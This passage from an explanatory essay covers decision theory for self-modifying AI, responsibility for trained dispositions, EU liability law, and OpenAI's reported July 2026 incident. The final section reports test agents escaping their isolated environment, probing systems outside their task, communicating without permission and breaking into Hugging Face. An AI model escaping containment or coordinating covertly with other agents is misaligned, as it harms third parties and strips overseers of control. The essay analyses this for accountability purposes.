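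Soares and Fallenstein then change the case of the virus so that the blackmailer holds the agent's original code and uses it to predict whether the agent will rewrite itself to refuse. A CDT agent reasons that rewriting itself now can't change what the blackmailer concludes from the old code. If he concludes that it will refuse, he won't attack anyway, and if he concludes that it will pay, refusing will cost it another $50 million. It therefore stays as it is, and he attacks. If it were certain of an attack, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite. An agent that expected the blackmailer's prediction to match its own decision would instead rewrite itself and avoid the attack, so agents that start with different decision theories needn't converge. The case doesn't prove that CDT is wrong, because a convinced causal decision theorist could defend each of the CDT agent's steps.

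The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a CDT system and an EDT system can each rewrite themselves on day 10. One predictor scanned them on day 5, and another will scan them on day 15. Each predictor forecasts their final choices with 90 percent accuracy and then offers them the standard boxes. The CDT system rewrites itself to one-box for the second predictor but still two-boxes for the first, so its average total is 900,000 + 101,000 = 1,001,000. The EDT system one-boxes for both, for an average total of 1,800,000. They had the same goal and the same freedom to change, so the difference comes from the theories they started with.

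A system that can rewrite itself also might not do so. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models an agent whose every action includes a choice of the policy it will follow next. It proves that such an agent can be designed to be capable of any change to itself but never make one. A developer who leaves the choice of decision theory to her system therefore influences both whether it reconsiders and how it judges the alternatives. For example, if Moonshot asked the version of Kimi that had trained in games against its copies how a successor should decide, the advice would come from a model that those games had already moved towards CDT.

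Delay can still be useful because the developer may understand the problem better in a year, so she has a reason to train a system that puts off irreversible changes to itself and lets people retrain it. But a predictor has less reason to rely on the disposition of a system that its developer can still retrain, so delay could cost her the million that a committed one-boxer would probably win.

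## Who is responsible for how a trained system decides

A developer may release a system whose disposition hurts someone without ever having considered these reasons. Suppose a company trains self-driving cars in simulated traffic against copies of themselves, using the standard self-play update that credits each car only with its own reward. The cars learn to drive aggressively towards each other, much as copies in the prisoner's dilemma learn to defect. Two cars later meet on a narrow road, neither gives way, and the crash injures a passenger. Nobody at the company wanted the cars to drive this way, and the engineer who chose the update had never heard of causal decision theory.

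### Control and foresight

People usually have an excuse for harm they couldn't control or couldn't reasonably have foreseen. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists intention, foreseeability and control as the traditional conditions for culpability, or blameworthiness for wrongdoing. A person needn't meet all three in full, since we also blame people for harm they caused carelessly.

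The engineer affected how the cars decide without intending to, and how much control she had depends on the kind of system she was training. In a simple simulator she probably had a lot, because crediting each car with both cars' rewards would have trained them to give way. With a large language model she would have less. If the best alternative setting only lowers the chance of an aggressive system from 60 to 40 percent, she can make the harm less likely but can't rule it out.

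Whether she could have foreseen the result depends on how we describe it. She didn't know the term CDT, so she couldn't have foreseen that her cars would behave as CDT recommends. But even without any philosophy, she could have foreseen that cars of the same make would meet, and that nobody had checked how they would treat each other. She also didn't need to predict this particular road or crash, only that something of the kind might happen.

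An engineer can also reasonably foresee more as research appears. In 2015 she would have found little about how self-play affects cooperation. Overlooking that effect is harder to excuse in 2026, when she can read Vadori's proof about shared networks or the account of Kimi's training against copies of itself.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reconstruct the argument, people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. The behaviour of machines that learn from their surroundings is very hard or impossible to predict and control, so nobody is responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be to blame for some of the harm they cause.

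The Kimi experiment only partly supports the claim about prediction, since the researchers foresaw the defection but not how far the change would spread. Matthias's argument is therefore stronger for side effects of training than for behaviour that training directly rewarded.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that such gaps in responsibility are neither new nor always a problem. When a bridge collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, we accept that nobody is to blame. They think we can accept the same for learning machines if using them lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and meets a tolerance for failure set as low as the technology allows.

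Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that this reply assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while the debate about AI is largely about whether anyone can set a comparable standard. The objection is especially strong for decision dispositions. There seems to be no agreed test of how a system treats its copies, and no agreed limit on how often it may fail such a test. There are hardly any usual precautions, so a developer who truthfully says she took them all may still have done very little.

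They also argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps. Besides culpability, they discuss moral accountability (being able to explain one's reasons to others), public accountability (the duty of officials to explain their conduct to a public forum) and active responsibility (the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared values). An engineer can fail in active responsibility because she doesn't realise she has the duty, or because she knows but lacks the skill or motivation to act on it. The engineer who picked the self-play update probably didn't realise she had it, since nobody told her that how the cars treat each other was her concern.

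Large bureaucracies and companies produced these gaps before learning machines did. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems to be to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if people can regularly escape blame, they will take less care, victims will be less likely to be compensated, and the public may look for a scapegoat. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* is more optimistic and challenges the pessimists to say exactly what the problem is.

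### Blame, negligence and repair

Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the engineer is supposed to be responsible for. Blaming her for the result itself, the aggressive cars and the crash, is the hardest to justify because it requires that she could have foreseen and prevented that result. The case for this blame weakens as her control gets less precise.

Blame for negligence concerns her own conduct, such as picking a setting without looking into it or releasing the cars without a test. Her imprecise control over what training produces is no excuse, because she can still choose whether to run a test. It may even count against her, since someone who can't predict what her training will produce has more reason to examine the product than someone who can.

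The American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough rule for such cases in 1947. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the cars are aggressive towards copies, which would lead to $20 million of harm. A simulator test costs $50,000 and finds the problem four times in five. If it does, the company holds the cars back and spends $1 million on retraining them. The expected benefit and cost are

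harm prevented: 0.1 · 0.8 · 20,000,000 = 1,600,000
cost of testing and retraining: 50,000 + 0.1 · 0.8 · 1,000,000 = 130,000

Skipping the test is negligent by Hand's rule, even if the company doesn't know how to train a defensive car at the first attempt, because it can still withhold an aggressive one. Another company that skipped the same test but got defensive cars by luck was just as careless, although it has harmed nobody.

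Someone can have a duty to answer for harm and repair it even when nobody was negligent. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We don't blame him, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no more involved than a bystander and drove on. Similarly, a company that earned money from the cars and holds the records that would explain the crash owes the passenger an explanation, even if no available test would have revealed the problem. Whether it also owes her money is more controversial. Charging the company for something it couldn't have prevented seems unfair, but so does leaving the cost with a passenger who had even less control. The company can also insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers.

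### Whether the system shares the responsibility

A company might answer that the car made the decision. The zygote argument, which the philosopher Alfred Mele set out in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), bears on whether a designer's responsibility rules out her product's own. Mele imagines a deterministic universe, where earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens later. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into Ernie, a thoughtful and self-controlled man who will deliberate and then bring the event about.

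1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie isn't morally responsible for anything he does.
2. In a deterministic universe, no relevant difference separates Ernie's origin from that of an ordinary person.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is morally responsible for anything.

Mele presents this as a serious challenge to people who think determinism and responsibility are compatible, but doesn't commit himself to the conclusion. Some defenders of compatibility, such as Michael McKenna, reject the first step. They hold Ernie responsible however he came about, because he understands reasons and controls himself as well as anyone. Others reject the second step and say Diana's plan makes his case different, because it turns him into her instrument.

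The second reply has an odd consequence for trained systems. Suppose two developers produce systems with identical weights, one by design and the other by accident. If a designer's plan removes her product's responsibility, only the accidental system could be responsible for its choices, although the two would always behave alike. McKenna's reply avoids this by looking at what the system can understand and do. By that standard, the parcel cart clearly isn't responsible for anything. Whether some language models have those abilities is open to dispute. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) asks whether anger at an AI system is as misplaced as anger at a broken-down car.

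Neither reply clears Diana of responsibility, because she foresaw what Ernie would do and made him so that he would do it. Any responsibility Ernie has doesn't reduce hers, just as a burglar's guilt doesn't reduce the guilt of the person who hired him. So the company can't excuse itself by arguing that its car is a responsible agent. A better excuse is that the company differs from Diana because it neither planned the crash nor knew it was coming.

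### Natural selection and parents

Natural selection, like training, shaped dispositions without planning them, but nobody was negligent, because nobody could have looked ahead and done otherwise. If people inherit a tendency to retaliate, nobody is responsible for the tendency itself. People are responsible for how they respond to it, including the person who has it, those who raise her, and those who write the laws she lives under. An optimizer is as blind as selection, but a developer doesn't have the same excuse, because somebody started the optimizer and could have stopped it.

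Parents are a closer comparison because they shape a person without specifying how she will decide. They choose where she lives, where she goes to school and what they praise her for. We usually don't blame them for a particular thing she does as an adult, but we might blame them for neglecting her or teaching her to cheat. While she is small, we also expect them to supervise her and to repair or replace what she breaks. The same distinctions apply to the engineer, and imprecise control affects them in the same way.

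Comparing developers to parents excuses developers less than it may seem to. Parents hand responsibility over gradually as a child learns to understand reasons and answer for her actions. A company has nobody to hand it to unless its system acquires those abilities, however many copies the company sells. Companies can also test a system in ways that would be cruel or impossible with a child, and can decide not to release it.

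### Dividing responsibility among the people involved

The engineer was only one of the people who made the crash possible. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, by Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), proposes addressing responsibility gaps through "shared responsibilization", in which several people take on responsibility together. For a trained system, it would be reasonable to divide responsibility according to what each person can change and find out.

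| Who | What she decides | What others can fairly ask of her |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | which texts or examples go into training | to record what they contain, including examples about copies and predictors |
| Reward designer | whose results count and whether the partner stays fixed | to know which way the update pushes in simple games |
| Fine-tuner | what the finished model learns next | to compare its choices before and after |
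| Deployer | where the system runs and whom it meets | to find out whether copies will meet, and to watch what happens |
| Manager | how long testing lasts and whether to release | to ensure that someone has each of these tasks |

These responsibilities don't have to add up to 100 percent. Suppose the crash needed both the aggressive update and a decision to run many cars of the same make in one town. The reward designer and the deployer could each have prevented it alone, and neither is excused because the other could have stopped it too. By contrast, if three suppliers each provided enough text to teach a model that defecting is rational, none of them could have prevented that result alone by withholding her text. A supplier can still be negligent if she never checked what she supplied, and a manager who could have turned down all three had more power to prevent the result than any of them.

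A supplier of general text can't anticipate every use of it. The further someone is from the final product, the less she can foresee, and the more her duty is to pass on accurate information. The deployer often knows best whether copies of the system will meet, but she may have no access to the weights or the training records. If the developer doesn't tell her how it behaves towards copies of itself, each may assume the other has checked.

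### Product liability in the European Union

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including cloud services, as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. In moral terms, the manufacturer has a duty to repair the harm even if it isn't to blame.

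According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a product is generally defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider whether the product continues to learn after release. The company's intentions aren't part of the test, so it doesn't matter that nobody chose the cars' disposition. The passenger could argue that people are entitled to expect two cars of the same make to get past each other.

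She may not be able to prove much about the training. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence, and that a defendant may have to compile documents that don't yet exist. A company that never recorded how its cars treat copies would have trouble showing that it had considered the matter.

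The company's best hope is the state-of-the-art defence in Article 11. It escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when it released the product or while it still controlled it. The company's own ignorance is irrelevant because the standard is objective. The defence would probably fail here, since anybody could have discovered the defect by putting two of the cars in a simulator. It would have a better chance if no known test could have revealed the disposition. But according to the directive's preamble, manufacturers should remain liable when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Article 18 also lets member states exclude the defence for particular kinds of product.

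The directive would do little about purely financial harm. Suppose two shops use the same pricing agent, and the two copies keep prices high because each expects the other to do the same. Customers overpay, but nobody is injured. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to persons, but not for lost money. Since copies and predictors seem most likely to matter in negotiation and trading, the directive doesn't cover many of the most likely losses from an unintended decision disposition. Companies also can't bring claims under it, because it protects only natural persons.

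According to Eversheds Sutherland, the directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market as its manufacturer. The directive's test is whether the change creates or increases a risk that the original manufacturer hadn't assessed. A short round of fine-tuning that made a car aggressive towards its copies could therefore be enough. If the original manufacturer and the modifier are both liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from either without first working out their shares.

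National law isn't yet uniform. Germany published its act on 27 October 2026, and it applies to products released from 9 December. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain in late October as still at an early stage. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although courts should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Products released before 9 December stay under the 1985 rules, so the two regimes will coexist for about ten years. In Britain, the Law Commission is still consulting on whether to treat software as a product.

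Victims whose claims fall outside the directive usually have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make this easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, under which courts can presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise.

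### The duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly tells companies what to do before anything goes wrong, so it is closer to active responsibility. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. According to Mondaq, lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Suppose two copies of a safety system control neighbouring parts of a power grid, and each can hold back reserve power that the other needs. The provider would eventually have to consider how the copies interact, because this could disrupt the electricity supply. In December 2026 the provider doesn't yet have that duty under the Act, and the pricing agent probably isn't high-risk.

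Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had duties since August 2025. All of them must document their models, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. When identifying risks, providers who follow it consider a list of model tendencies that includes colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them. These two tendencies cover much of the harm that could result from how a model decides when it interacts with copies of itself, so a provider who follows the code could hardly claim not to have considered copies.

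The code also deals with the problem of many hands inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Assigning these tasks makes it harder for everyone to assume that a colleague has run the test, though it doesn't settle who is to blame.

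Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, whether someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties depends mainly on how much computation she uses. As a rule of thumb, she takes on those duties for her changes if she uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, she would need more than 10²⁵. The 70 training steps that made Kimi defect against its copies would almost certainly fall far short of such a threshold. A small firm could therefore reverse a model's disposition without becoming its provider under the guidelines, although it might count as a manufacturer under the product liability directive if it sold the result. Under the separate rules for high-risk systems, someone becomes a provider if she substantially modifies such a system, puts her own name on it, or changes another system's purpose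 so that it becomes high-risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

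Training had nevertheless encouraged such behaviour. OpenAI found that a model had received positive rewards for probing systems outside its task, and that this became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. In rare cases, agents had also learned to communicate with each other without permission, and training reinforced this too. OpenAI believes this communication began as a generalisation from exercises where agents were supposed to work together. This doesn't show that the agents reasoned as EDT recommends, because agents who can exchange useful information have ordinary causal reasons to cooperate. But it is a case of developers rewarding one kind of cooperation between instances and getting another.

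OpenAI accepted a good deal of responsibility in a post on the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company wrote that "this incident should never have occurred". It acknowledged that it hadn't extended all the safeguards from its public products to these tests, and that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings had contributed. In late May, one team had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff looked into further activity and advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The leaders who dealt with a related failure in early July didn't realise what the agents' communication meant. This is an ordinary case of the problem of many hands, in which some people in the company had the relevant knowledge but the people who needed it did not.

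The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post says they "should have". This difference matters for negligence because "should have" implies more than that an earlier response was possible. It is closer to an admission that the company failed to meet a standard, though the words "with the benefit of hindsight" soften it.

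OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Eight days earlier, Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) had reported that the company was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These steps mostly concern its active responsibility for future models.

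Hugging Face asked for a different kind of repair. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted complete records of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers working on defences. Neither request depends on showing that anyone at OpenAI was to blame. OpenAI hadn't publicly agreed to either when Jacobs wrote.

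The new European rules would have been little help to Hugging Face even if they had applied in July. Companies can't claim under the product liability directive, and OpenAI hadn't put the research model on the market. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover that model. Criminal law doesn't fit the case well either. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence is knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

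California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and based much of his case on carelessness. He calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. If that is true, it could also count against OpenAI, since a widely known problem is easier to foresee.

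Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the incident a complete mistake but rejects Bonta's account of it. In Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), he defends releasing systems step by step, arguing that some risks appear only after a product is released. That may be true of many unintended dispositions, but it is a weaker defence here because the model mainly responsible was supposed to stay isolated, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents get past the isolation limits more than a month before the attack.
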